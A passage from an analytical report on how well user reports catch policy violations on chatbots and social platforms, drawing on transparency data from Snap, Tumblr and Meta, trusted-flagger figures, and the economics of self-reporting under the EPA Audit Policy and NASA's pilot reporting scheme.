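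That isn't a reporting rate, since most answers presumably gave the developers nothing to complain about. The study also used a language model to look for satisfaction or frustration in what developers typed next, and found one or the other, nearly always frustration, in about 8% of turns. Only 32 of these roughly 2,900 turns, about 1%, also had a rating. The language model matched human judgement in only 75% of the cases the researchers checked, but the result suggests that users often react to a bad answer without rating it.

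Nam and colleagues attribute the lack of ratings to people's reluctance to interrupt their work. Typing a complaint into the chat may also get the user a better answer straight away, which a rating does not. Developers using a work tool are a narrow group, and someone who receives a frightening or abusive reply may be more motivated to report it than someone whose code doesn't run. *Feedback by Design* (2026) points out that machine-learning research mostly treats feedback as a training signal, without examining why users so rarely give it in detail.

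Some of the reasons people don't report what they see on social media probably apply to chatbots too. A user who gets a bad answer can ask again or close the window, and may see no need to report it. Users also have as much reason to doubt that anyone will act on a report as they do on social media. They have less reason to expect somebody else to report a private chat, since no other user sees it, but they may assume that the company is already monitoring it.

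Other obstacles have no close equivalent in Ofcom's trials, where participants watched clips they hadn't chosen. A chatbot user has asked for the answer and may be pleased with it. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that, in two collections of real chatbot conversations, user messages that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than those that led to negative feedback or those chosen at random. Some users may ask for abusive material and be happy to receive it, but the difference is too small to support much of a conclusion.

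Like the person asking about painkillers, users may also fail to recognise a harmful answer. Nam and colleagues note that a developer can be satisfied with an answer that is plausible but subtly wrong.

Ofcom's prompt seems the idea most worth testing in chatbots. Providers already ask some users for a reason after a thumbs-down, but this misses people who complain in words instead. A chatbot could respond to a message such as "that's dangerous advice" by offering to send the exchange to the provider's safety staff. The coding study suggests that such a trigger would reach far more people than the rating buttons do. The offer would sometimes appear by mistake, and people would tire of it if it appeared whenever they were annoyed. It would not reach users who are grateful for a harmful answer.

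### How much reporting can catch

A shorter version of the earlier calculation of losses gives the coverage of user reports:

**share of violations caught = share with a willing witness × reporting rate × share handled correctly**

A willing witness is someone who sees the violation, recognises it and wouldn't mind the provider finding out. Correct handling means the provider recognises the report as valid and takes suitable action. The same formula applies to harmful outputs.

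To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 10% of violations have a willing witness, witnesses report 20% of those, and the provider handles half of the reports correctly. Out of 1,000 violations, 100 would have a willing witness, 20 would be reported, and the provider would handle 10 correctly, for a coverage of 1%.

| Illustrative change | Willing witness | Reporting rate | Handled correctly | Caught |
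|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 20% | 50% | 1% |
| A prompt doubles reporting | 10% | 40% | 50% | 2% |
| Every willing witness reports | 10% | 100% | 50% | 5% |
| The provider makes no mistakes | 10% | 20% | 100% | 2% |
| Twice as many violations have a willing witness | 20% | 20% | 50% | 2% |

The design of the reporting tool most directly affects the reporting rate, and Ofcom's trials suggest that the effect can be large. Clearer categories may also help the provider handle reports correctly. The share of violations with a willing witness is harder to change because it depends mostly on who is present and what they want. A provider could raise it a little, for instance by labelling AI-generated images so that victims know whom to contact. But in this example, even a perfect reporting tool would leave 95% of violations uncaught.

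A single estimate of coverage for all violations can mislead, because the factors vary together. Public chatbots, for example, have more witnesses than private conversations, and those witnesses may also be more willing to report. Separate estimates for each kind of violation are better.

Here, a violation counts as reported if at least one person reports it, so the reporting rate rises with the number of witnesses, as with the fake-bank chatbot. The rate rises less if each witness leaves the reporting to others.

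A higher reporting rate can lower the share of reports handled correctly, because it creates more work. If a prompt to report doubled the rate but halved that share, the provider would catch no more violations than before. Whether that happens depends partly on how many of the additional reports are accurate.

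## How accurate user reports are, and what happened when Meta relied on them more

When violations are rare, even careful users send many wrong reports. If 0.08% of a million posts break the rules, there are 800 violating posts and 999,200 harmless ones. If users report 20% of the violating posts and 0.02% of the harmless ones, the platform gets 160 correct reports and about 200 wrong ones. Only 44% of the reports are right, even though a violating post is a thousand times as likely to be reported as a harmless one.

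More generally, let p be the share of posts that break the rules, r the share of those that users report, and w the share of harmless posts that users report by mistake. Then:

**precision = pr ÷ (pr + (1 − p)w)**

| Posts that violate | Violating posts reported | Harmless posts reported | Correct reports | Wrong reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008% | 20% | 0.02% | 16 | 200 | 7% |
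| 0.08% | 20% | 0.02% | 160 | 200 | 44% |
| 0.8% | 20% | 0.02% | 1,600 | 198 | 89% |
| 0.08% | 40% | 0.06% | 320 | 600 | 35% |

Users are equally careful in the first three rows, so precision rises from 7% to 89% only because violations become more common. In the last row, a prompt like Ofcom's has doubled the reporting of violations and tripled the reporting of harmless posts, so the platform's staff have to read 920 reports instead of 360. Whether the extra reading is worthwhile depends on how much staff time the platform has and how serious the violations are.

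Real violations can be about this rare. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues had native speakers label 540,000 tweets, sampled from all public tweets posted on one day in September 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful. At that rate, with the reporting behaviour from the first three rows, precision would be 74%.

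Classifiers have the same problem. None that Tonneau and colleagues tested could find most of the hateful tweets without also flagging many harmless ones. But the best classifiers put about half of the hateful tweets in their highest-scoring 3.2%. In a million tweets, that group would contain 32,000 tweets, of which roughly 1,450, or less than 5%, would be hateful. That is far too low for automatic removal, but it is about 16 times the rate in a random sample, so the scores help reviewers decide what to read first. User reports with low precision can be useful in the same way.

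A chatbot's report button will probably attract many reports that have nothing to do with safety. Answers that are merely wrong or annoying are presumably much more common than dangerous ones, so they may account for most reports even if users rarely press the wrong button.

### How often platforms act on reports

Platforms rarely publish the precision of user reports. Some publish the number of reports and the number of actions that followed, which gives a rough substitute. Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers Snapchat for the second half of 2025. Users sent 22.1 million reports through the app, and Snap took 6.9 million enforcement actions in response, or 31 for every 100 reports. The ratio varies enormously by category:

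| Category | Reports | Actions after reports | Actions per 100 reports | Share of all actions in the category that followed reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 8,246,730 | 4,238,019 | 51 | 73% |
| Drugs | 520,572 | 259,237 | 50 | 23% |
| Child sexual exploitation and abuse | 1,736,669 | 819,339 | 47 | 62% |
| Hate speech | 907,230 | 335,547 | 37 | 98% |
| Harassment and bullying | 4,538,512 | 622,465 | 14 | 98% |
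| Self-harm and suicide | 356,875 | 39,437 | 11 | 73% |
| Terrorism and violent extremism | 303,137 | 1,981 | 0.7 | 9% |
| False information | 795,267 | 5,202 | 0.7 | 99% |

The last two columns are calculated from Snap's totals. Snap's own percentage column shows each category's share of all the actions that followed reports, not the share of reports that Snap acted on.

Most harassment reports led to no action, yet almost all of Snap's enforcement against harassment began with a report. If Snap ignored these reports because they were usually wrong, it would miss nearly all the harassment it now finds. Snap's automated tools found most of the drug and terrorism violations it acted on. Harassment often depends on who is speaking to whom, which the target knows but a classifier may not be able to detect.

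These ratios only approximate precision. Several people can report the same account, which may lead to only one action. Users also choose the wrong category, which could explain part of the very low figure for terrorism. Snap's median time from report to action was about a minute, which leaves little time for careful human review, so some actions may be mistakes.

Tumblr's figures are tiny, but they show how much the choice of category matters. According to *Transparency Report Update* (2025), from Tumblr's owner, Automattic, Tumblr received 105 reports of illegal content in the first half of 2025. Of these, 76% concerned a violation of some kind, up from 56% in the previous half-year. Of the 16 reports about terrorism, 12 led to suspensions, but all for something else, usually violent content. The other four led to no action.

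Automattic takes the overall rise as a sign that users are getting better at reporting. Part of the rise may instead come from a change in what they reported, because reports of hate speech more than doubled and 85% of those reports led to some action.

Notices that require legal knowledge are less accurate. On WordPress.com in the second half of 2025, 31% of illegal-content notices were invalid or named no type of violation, according to Automattic. Automattic's *Government Information Requests*, which also covers intellectual property, reports that in the same period Tumblr found 46% of 2,811 copyright notices valid and removed material in response to only six of 192 trademark notices.

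These numbers are a poor basis for ranking platforms. Jodel's *July 2025* (2026) implies that the social app acted on about 70% of reports of discrimination and violence, but the data cover only Saudi Arabia. According to Digiday, X received 224 million user reports in the first half of 2024 and removed or labelled 10.7 million posts. The number of posts was under 5% of the number of reports, but thousands of people may have reported the same post, and X found some of the posts without user reports.

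European law has not yet made such figures comparable across platforms, as it was supposed to. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared the first standardised DSA reports of eight large platforms with the public database where the same platforms must log each moderation decision. The two sources should agree, but for the second half of 2025, Snapchat's report listed 2,961 actions that followed Article 16 notices, while the database had 1,755,538. X's report listed 388,095 and the database none. Facebook's figures were much closer, with 155,213 in the report and 186,213 in the database. Until platforms count the same things, their figures are better for following one platform over time than for comparing several.

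### False reports in bulk

The wrong reports described so far were honest mistakes, but some people send false reports deliberately, and software makes this easy. In the second half of 2024, Tumblr received 129 ordinary trademark notices. According to Automattic's *Tumblr Transparency Report*, it also received 13,425 mass-created ones related to gambling spam, none of which led to a removal for trademark infringement.

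Money can motivate inaccurate reports. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) describes a monitoring company, Enforcity, that sent AI-generated copyright notices about material Automattic did not host. Staff processed 838 of these in half a year, and Enforcity kept sending them after Automattic explained the problem. Automattic suspects that clients pay such companies for each report, whether or not it is accurate. Bug bounties can attract many poor reports for a similar reason.

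Other people send reports to silence someone. Automattic says lawyers and private individuals cite EU law to demand the removal of posts they call defamatory, even though the posts may be lawful opinion. These claims are harder to dismiss than mass-created spam because a moderator often can't tell whether an accusation about a stranger is true.

Coordinated reporting is especially damaging if a platform treats the number of reports as a sign of severity. If 200 accounts agree to report one harmless post in the original example, precision falls from 44% to 29%. That post also has more reports than any other, so it may go to the top of the queue. Counting reported posts instead of reports would limit the damage, but the platform would lose useful information when 200 people honestly report the same post.

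How vulnerable AI providers are to malicious reports depends on the product. Strangers can't mass-report a private conversation because they can't see it, but they could mass-report a public custom chatbot, for instance to get a competitor's removed. A user could also coax a model into saying something terrible and then report it as if it were an ordinary answer, though the provider can check this by reading the whole conversation.

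### Trusted flaggers

Under Article 22 of the DSA, national regulators can name expert organisations as trusted flaggers, whose notices online platforms must deal with first. The idea is to get accurate reports by choosing the reporters instead of training everyone.

France's first trusted flagger was e-Enfance, a child-protection association that runs the 3018 helpline. According to its *Transparency Report 2025* (2026), a team that includes psychologists and lawyers assesses each case. Of the 44,028 cases e-Enfance handled in 2025, 1,946 led to trusted-flagger notices. Preparing a report takes an average of 60 to 75 minutes. At an hour each, Snapchat's 22 million reports from half a year would require more than 20,000 people working full time, so experts can handle the worst or most difficult cases but can't replace ordinary reports.

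TikTok removed content after 83% of e-Enfance's 1,021 notices. The rate was 55.5% for the 326 notices to Instagram, 43% for the 227 to Snapchat, 34.5% for the 52 to YouTube and 23% for the 65 to X. Roblox received seven notices and removed nothing in response.

The same specialists wrote all of these reports. The content may have differed between platforms, but it seems unlikely that e-Enfance was right four times out of five about TikTok and less than once in four about X. The share of reports that a platform acts on therefore depends heavily on the platform, and a low share is weak evidence that the reporters were wrong. Tonneau and colleagues found 80% of hateful tweets still online after five months, so Twitter could easily have failed to act on a correct report of hate speech.

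Part of the problem is how platforms receive notices. Meta, TikTok and Discord each have a dedicated portal where e-Enfance can follow its notices. X and Roblox make trusted flaggers use a general form or email address. Some smaller services don't recognise trusted flagger status, and a few have no working way to report anything. The accounting firm KPMG found that the rules on trusted flaggers and on protection against misuse were among those that drew the most negative opinions in audits under the DSA.

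Priority still seems worth having. *Fact sheet No. 9* from INACH, a network of organisations that monitor online hate, concludes that platforms leave up most hateful comments that regular users report, and calls trusted status essential for getting them removed.

e-Enfance counted 845 removals by TikTok in 2025. But Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok reported only 120 actions following notices from all trusted flaggers in the second half of the year, or 163 according to the public database. Most of the removals could have happened before July, though it seems more likely that e-Enfance and TikTok counted differently.

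Expert reporters could help AI providers by reporting public chatbots and conversations that a victim chooses to share, though their reports of shared conversations may not get priority. More than half of e-Enfance's removal requests concerned private messaging services, which fall outside the trusted-flagger rules, so each company handled them under its own procedures.

### Meta waits for more reports

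In January 2025, Meta gave user reports a larger role on Facebook and Instagram. Its filters, which had looked for every kind of violation, would now focus on illegal and high-severity ones, and Meta would wait for someone to report less severe violations before acting. In the announcement, which Tech Policy Press transcribed, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the trade-off was that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but wrongly remove fewer posts.

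According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of items a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in every ten removals were mistakes, leaving aside large spam attacks. Meta said it had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%.

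Over the same period, Meta published estimates of prevalence, the share of content views that are views of violating content. Its summaries give these figures and explanations for Facebook:

| Quarter | Violent and graphic content | Bullying and harassment | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | 0.06–0.07% | Last quarter before the change |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | 0.07–0.08% | People shared more violating content; for violent content, also the work to reduce mistakes |
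| Q2 2025 | Rose, size not given | Not listed as a notable change | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Rose, size not given | Largely new reviewer training and workflows, which affect how staff label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Not listed as a notable change | Adjustments to proactive detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Not listed as a notable change | Real-world events |

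The measured prevalence of violent content has roughly tripled since the end of 2024, from six or seven views in 10,000 to about 20. Bullying rose slightly at first and again in the third quarter of 2025. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which covers the first half of 2026, does not list bullying among the exceptions to otherwise stable prevalence.

Meta also found less by itself, reporting a fall in its proactive rate across a range of policy areas. The trade publication Social Media Today put the drop for bullying at 12% in the first quarter of 2025 and 20% over the first three quarters. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) notes that Meta acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content on Facebook in the first quarter, the fewest since 2018.

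The proactive rate can fall even if users don't report more. If a platform's systems find 90 violations and users report another 10, the rate is 90%. If the systems then find only 45 and users still report 10, the rate drops to 82%.

When Meta began relying more on user reports, they seem to have replaced few of the automatic removals it stopped making. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026) describes an analysis by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group critical of Meta. In the six months after the change, Meta's automatic removals fell from 35 million pieces of content to 17.2 million, while user reports rose from 3 million to 3.5 million. Even if every additional report was correct and led to a removal, users replaced less than 3% of the lost automatic removals.

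Many of those 17.8 million lost removals may have been mistakes. If a fifth of the original 35 million removals were mistakes and Meta stopped making them entirely, that would explain 7 million of the drop. The other 10.8 million must come from looser rules, people posting fewer violations, or violations that stayed up. User reports plainly did not replace the lost removals, although it is unclear how many needed replacing.

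### What caused the changes

Meta says it now makes far fewer enforcement mistakes and that most kinds of violation are about as prevalent as before. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) introduced a worldwide figure for enforcement precision, the share of removals that are correct. Precision was over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026 it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

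Critics answer that a company that removes less will naturally make fewer mistakes. If 150 of its 1,000 removals are wrong, and it halves its removals without getting better at choosing them, it will make 75 mistakes instead of 150. Engadget notes that Meta did not explain how it calculated that mistakes had halved in the United States. The worldwide precision figures suggest a real but perhaps modest improvement on the "one or two in ten" of December 2024. They cover every kind of removal, so they don't measure the accuracy of the reports Meta now depends on.

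It is also hard to know what caused the rise in violent content, because while Meta was asking users to do more, it also switched off some automated systems, improved others and raised the confidence its systems needed before removing anything. Violent and graphic content is also not an ideal test of relying on reports. According to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026), the areas where Meta scaled back proactive enforcement were hateful conduct, bullying, and violence and incitement, which Meta treats as a separate category from graphic material.

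Still, Meta's explanations suggest that automated enforcement matters. It attributed the increase in the second quarter of 2025 to its efforts to reduce mistakes, an explanation that doesn't make the company look good. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the fall at the end of 2025 to adjustments in proactive detection. Events may then have pushed the figures up. Violent content rose by about 0.05 percentage points on both Facebook and Instagram between the end of 2025 and mid-2026, which would fit a period of wars or attacks that people posted about widely.

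Changes in measurement also make the figures harder to compare. Reviewers estimate prevalence by labelling samples, and better training can make them find more violations in the same material. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributed an earlier measured rise in violent content to improved labelling. Meta also said it would start using AI to help measure prevalence in the reports after March 2026, so the latest figures may not be fully comparable with the older ones.

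The bullying figures are less reassuring than they look because they could miss a rise in the kind of bullying for which Meta most needs reports. On the bullying page of its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, Meta explains that it relies on people to report bullying because the behaviour is so personal. But its prevalence estimate counts only cases that a reviewer can recognise without a deeper understanding of the context. If a classmate posts a picture of a pig under someone's photograph every day, for example, only the target may know what it means.

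The Center for Countering Digital Hate looked for a rise in abuse directly. It used AI models to classify nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives, and found that abusive comments had tripled in the six months after the change. But the total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, partly because Meta began recommending more political content. Allowing for this changes the result considerably:

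| Type of comment | Six months before | Six months after | Share of comments before | Share of comments after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 0.08% | 0.14% |
| Hateful comments | 6,900 | Over 30,000 | 0.31% | 0.54% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 0.71% | 0.71% |

As a share of comments, threats and hate rose about 70% rather than fourfold, and bullying didn't rise. The politicians still received far more abuse, which matters to them, but much of the increase came from the larger audience. The period after the change was also the start of a new presidency, which may have made political comments angrier. The models' labels were about 79% accurate, so the smaller differences deserve some caution.

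Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). That claim and the campaigners' findings can both be true, because comments to 100 politicians are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook. Meta had also relaxed its rules on speech about gender and sexual identity, so some posts that used to count as hateful no longer do. The digital rights group SMEX argued that, because of this change, the figures for early 2025 probably do not reflect what is happening on the platforms.

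Critics have different objections. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, condemned the weaker hate-speech rules but thought that less automated flagging and more staff for appeals should, in theory, reduce wrongful censorship. The advocacy group GLAAD and two others want proactive enforcement back and an independent review of the changes.

An independent review that could only reanalyse Meta's published totals would have limited value. A better test would keep the old filters running on a random sample of posts, apply the same rules to all posts, and have outsiders label what remained online. Meta could then see how many violations users catch when the filters don't, and how many harmless posts they report. AI providers could run a similar test on public chatbots before deciding to wait for reports.

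## Why someone would report their own violation

Someone who has broken a provider's rules on purpose might still report it if they expect harsher treatment when someone else finds out first. Drivers report accidents they caused, companies report their own pollution, and some criminals confess, often for this reason. In economists' models, the choice to come forward depends on how likely the authority is to discover a violation without help and how much more lenient it is towards people who report themselves, both of which AI providers can influence.

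### When a self-report pays

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) begins with an authority that receives no self-reports. The authority examines people at random and fines anyone who has committed a harmful act. If the chance of an examination is p and the fine is s, a violator loses p × s on average. In the simplest version of the model, people care only about this average, so they commit the act if they gain at least that much from it.

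The authority then offers a smaller penalty, r, to people who report the act, and doesn't examine them. A violator can pay r for certain or say nothing and risk s. Reporting pays if:

**r ≤ p × s**

Suppose a ban would cost a user $200, counting lost work and the trouble of moving to another service, and the provider detects 10% of violations. A user who stays silent then loses $20 on average, so self-reporting is better only if its penalty is below $20. A suspension of a few days might be mild enough. At exactly $20 the user has no preference, and Kaplow and Shavell assume that people then tell the truth.

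But if the user can open a new account for $5, a ban costs only $5, and the threshold falls to 50 cents. The effort of filling in the form would put most people off, even without the penalty.

| Cost of a ban to the user | 1% chance of detection | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 5 cents | 50 cents | $2.50 |
| $200 | $2 | $20 | $100 |
| $500,000 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |

Leniency doesn't encourage violations in this model if the authority sets r equal to p × s, because a violator then expects to lose the same amount as before. In the $200 example, someone who would gain $10 from a violation still has no reason to commit it if reporting costs $20. If the provider cut the penalty for reporting to $5, that person would break the rule, report it and gain $5 overall.

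### What the authority gains

Self-reports save enforcement effort, because the authority doesn't have to examine people who have already confessed. Suppose a provider has 1,000 users, 100 of whom have violated its policy. Investigating a random 10% of users at $30 each costs $3,000. If all the violators report themselves, the provider investigates only 10% of the other 900, which costs $2,700 and deters violations just as well.

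But handling the reports also costs money. Kaplow and Shavell add a fixed cost, d, for collecting each penalty. If an examination costs c and happens with probability p, the saving per violator becomes pc − (1 − p)d. In the example this is $3 − 0.9d, so self-reporting saves money only if each case costs less than about $3.33 to process. A provider would struggle to keep the cost that low if a person had to read each confession and decide on a penalty. Self-reporting saves more when examinations are expensive or likely.

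Violators who report themselves also face less risk. Most people would rather pay $20 than take a 10% chance of losing $200, and some would pay $25 to avoid the gamble. The lower risk could matter a great deal to a small company whose only product runs on one provider's model, since a ban might close the business.

Kaplow and Shavell also consider penalties that are costly to impose, such as prison. When violators report themselves, an authority can threaten a long sentence and rarely have to carry it out. A ban is a little like prison because it is also costly to impose. The user loses $200 of value, and the provider loses a customer instead of collecting a fine. Both would be better off if the user reported the violation and accepted a milder penalty.

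Arun Malik independently reached a similar result in 1993, in a model of companies whose pollution depends partly on chance. A regulator that receives self-reports can audit less often, but it has to impose penalties more often. Whether self-reporting is worthwhile depends on how much audits cost relative to penalties.

### Why the authority still has to look for violations

People might report their own violations out of guilt or a wish to help, but a promise of leniency gives them no further reason to do so if they have no chance of being caught. Without that risk, they wouldn't pay even a small fine in exchange for confessing. Under the best scheme in Kaplow and Shavell's model, the authority therefore always examines some of the people who haven't reported anything.

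The authority has to examine some people who report a violation, as well as some who report nothing. Otherwise, people who had committed a serious violation could report a minor one and escape further attention. Suppose the penalty for self-reporting is $20 for a serious violation and $5 for a minor one, and the maximum penalty is $200. Under Kaplow and Shavell's formula, the authority would examine 10% of people who report nothing, 7.7% of those who report a minor violation, and none of those who report a serious one. A serious violator who reported only a minor violation would pay $5 and have a 7.7% chance of paying another $195. That averages $20, the same as the penalty for reporting the serious violation.

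The enforcement effort that self-reports save depends on how the authority finds violations. If it has to examine people one at a time, each confession saves an examination. If it knows about a harmful act but not who did it, as Hugging Face did after the break-in of July 2026, a confession ends the search. But a police officer watching a road for speeding has to be there however many drivers confess. Similarly, a provider that uses a classifier to check every prompt has to run it regardless of confessions.

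Real people report their own violations less often than the model predicts. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that the reduction in penalty for confessing may be too small, that people may underestimate their chance of being caught or not realise they have broken a rule, and that some know they are unlikely to be caught.

Companies in particular may not realise they have broken a rule unless they search for violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, give the example of Occidental Petroleum, which had to monitor 140,000 points for possible leaks at its Texas facilities. A search like this produces documents that a court can demand, and employees who know about a problem may tell the regulator. The higher chance of detection makes a company more willing to report a violation it has found, but a company that foresees this may prefer not to search.

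Other economists have studied how self-reporting affects the harm itself, and Stafford (2008) reviews several of their models in *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime*. In Robert Innes's work, self-reporting leads to more cleanup because companies that report a spill always deal with it, while those that keep quiet do so only if the regulator catches them. But both Innes and Anthony Heyes found that companies may take less care to prevent harm if they can report it cheaply afterwards. Lana Friesen showed that some companies will fix a problem and never disclose it. The recruitment company could do the same by quietly restoring its human review step, which would protect future applicants but not help those it had already rejected.

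### What US companies disclosed

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered leniency to companies that report their own violations. Under its Audit Policy, the EPA waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through systematic checks, discloses it within 21 days, corrects it within 60 days and takes steps to prevent another. A company that discovers the violation in some other way can get that part reduced by 75%. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm, and the company has to come forward before the EPA announces an inspection.

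The company must also pay back whatever it saved by breaking the rules. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) explains why with the example of a factory that skips several months of waste testing. If the factory could confess and keep the money it saved, it would have a reason to skip the tests deliberately.

The discount is generous in practice. According to Stafford's 2008 paper, the EPA recorded the penalty reduction for 70% of the disclosures it received between 2001 and 2005, and 97% of these ended in a complete waiver. Yet only about 1,500 of the 1.1 million facilities that the EPA regulated disclosed a violation in 2005.

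In 2001, five in every 10,000 hazardous-waste facilities disclosed a violation, while regulators found violations at about a third of those they inspected. A third is too high an estimate for the whole industry, because regulators choose facilities where they expect problems. Many of the facilities that disclosed nothing may have had nothing to disclose, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many violators kept quiet. Almost 90% of the facilities had gone five years without an inspection, so violators who kept quiet were unlikely to be caught.

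The violations that companies did disclose were mostly minor. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared about 3,400 violations from 137 Audit Policy cases with violations that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement between 1994 and 1999. Reporting and record-keeping failures made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations but only 17.0% of those the EPA found. A missing report can be more serious than a small leak, so they also compared the fines proposed before any discount. These too suggested that the disclosed violations were less serious.

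Counting individual violations probably exaggerates the difference. GTE, a telephone company, disclosed 600 violations at 314 sites, and 511 of them were failures to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. A few cases like this could make up most of the total.

Counting companies gives a similar but less extreme result. Stretesky's *Identifying Methods for Improving The Effectiveness of Audit Policies and Laws* compared 551 companies that disclosed violations in fiscal years 1999 and 2000 with 551 whose violations the EPA had discovered. Of the disclosing companies, 58% had broken a law that mainly requires companies to report the chemicals they hold or release, compared with 8% of the others.

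This pattern is partly due to the policy's terms, which exclude the most harmful violations and waive little of the fine when a company has saved a lot of money by not complying. Pfaff and Sanchirico also note that critics doubted the promise, because the policy is only a guideline for officials and left companies unsure whether they might face criminal charges. A company that doesn't fully trust the regulator can still report a missing form at little risk.

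### Whether inspections lead to self-reports

If Kaplow and Shavell are right, companies should disclose more when they expect inspectors. Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, summarise an earlier study of theirs, which found that facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced an inspection or enforcement action, or if the EPA had singled them out in a campaign to encourage disclosure. In Stafford's data on some 631,000 hazardous-waste facilities, inspections over the previous five years also predicted disclosure.

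Stretesky did not find that inspections made companies more likely to disclose their own violations. The companies that disclosed had received more inspections, averaging 0.89 per facility over two years compared with 0.37 for the others. But the difference disappeared after Stretesky allowed for company size, the type of violation and other factors. Each additional inspection multiplied the odds of disclosure by an estimated 1.04, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.94 to 1.16. Stretesky concluded that more enforcement would do little to encourage self-reports.

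The studies measured different things. Every company in Stretesky's comparison group had already been caught, and inspections are one of the main ways companies get caught. Suppose inspectors catch 10 companies and another 10 disclose. The EPA then doubles its inspections, and as a result 20 companies are caught and another 20 disclose. The extra inspections have doubled the number of disclosures, but disclosing companies still make up half of the known violators, so Stretesky's method would show no effect.

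This can't be the whole explanation. According to Toffel and Short, Stretesky and a colleague used a similar comparison for air-pollution violations and found more disclosure in industries and regions with many inspections. The later result may depend on which laws the study covers and what it controls for.

The studies that did find an effect also have a weakness. Inspectors visit facilities where they expect problems, and those facilities have more violations to disclose, so some of the link between inspections and disclosure could exist even if inspections frightened nobody into disclosing. I still think the evidence supports Kaplow and Shavell on the direction of the effect, because Stretesky's null result is what one would expect if inspections increase both disclosures and detected violations. None of these studies reliably estimates how many more self-reports an extra inspection produces.

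Information and legal promises also seem to matter. In Stretesky's main analysis, companies in industries that the EPA had targeted with letters about the policy had more than three times the odds of disclosing violations. The estimate was smaller and no longer statistically significant when Stretesky compared companies within the same industry. The letters seemed to make more difference to small companies, perhaps because large ones already had lawyers who knew about the policy.

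Stafford found more disclosure in states whose laws gave companies immunity from penalties for violations they reported. Laws that only kept internal audits confidential had no detectable effect. Companies may care more about avoiding penalties than about keeping their audits confidential.

### What companies did afterwards

A self-report is more useful if it leads to better behaviour. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) used a sample of 19,986 facilities to match 688 that had disclosed violations with others in the same industry that had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions over the previous two years. They followed the facilities for up to five years and counted accidental releases of toxic chemicals in a smaller group that had the necessary data.

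Toffel and Short found that after disclosing violations, facilities had 20% fewer accidental releases than the facilities they were matched with. The improvement was 23% among those with a clean recent record, but there was no significant change among those with a history of violations. A later version of the work, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), concluded that facilities that disclosed also complied better with the rules.

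Disclosure may not have caused the improvement. A company that hires a better safety manager might both disclose old violations and have fewer accidents, and matching facilities on their past records wouldn't account for the new manager. The facilities also reported the data on releases themselves. Even if disclosure only identifies companies that are already improving, it could help regulators decide where to send inspectors.

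Regulators did inspect these companies less. In the 2008 study, inspections fell by 17% after a disclosure, and the drop was again concentrated among facilities with clean records. But Stafford estimated that inspections of hazardous-waste facilities fell by about four-fifths in the year after a disclosure, and found that facilities with poor records gained the most. For a typical facility with a poor record, the chance of an inspection fell from 15.3% to 0.1%.

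These results conflict on which companies regulators reward. Toffel and Short studied air-pollution inspections over several years, whereas Stafford studied one year of hazardous-waste inspections and had only 325 disclosing facilities. The results may differ because different inspectors treated disclosures differently. Stafford's estimate is more worrying because if regulators almost stop inspecting a company with a poor record after it admits to some missing paperwork, the company can use the admission to hide something worse. In the invented example of serious and minor violations, by contrast, the authority reduced its examinations by only about a quarter after a minor confession.

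Broad promises of immunity carry a similar danger. Guerrero and Innes studied US states' laws on self-audits between 1989 and 2003. Limited immunity and protection for audit documents tended to reduce toxic pollution, but broad immunity increased it, apparently because companies had less reason to prevent violations.

### Pilots and corporate offenders

US pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't enforce aviation rules. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it has learned, so the report doesn't identify the pilot to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could punish them. If the FAA finds out about the violation another way, the pilot can avoid a fine or a suspended licence by showing a receipt for the report, although the FAA may still record the violation.

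The protection covers only unintended violations that involve no crime or accident. The pilot must report within ten days and must have had no FAA violation in the previous five years.

For the pilot, the report works like insurance. Suppose a suspension would cost $10,000 and the FAA has a 1% chance of discovering the mistake. Protection from the suspension is then worth $100, which easily justifies filling in a form. The report doesn't make discovery more likely, so the pilot gives up almost nothing by filing it. Detection still matters, because the protection would be worthless to a pilot who was certain that nobody had noticed.

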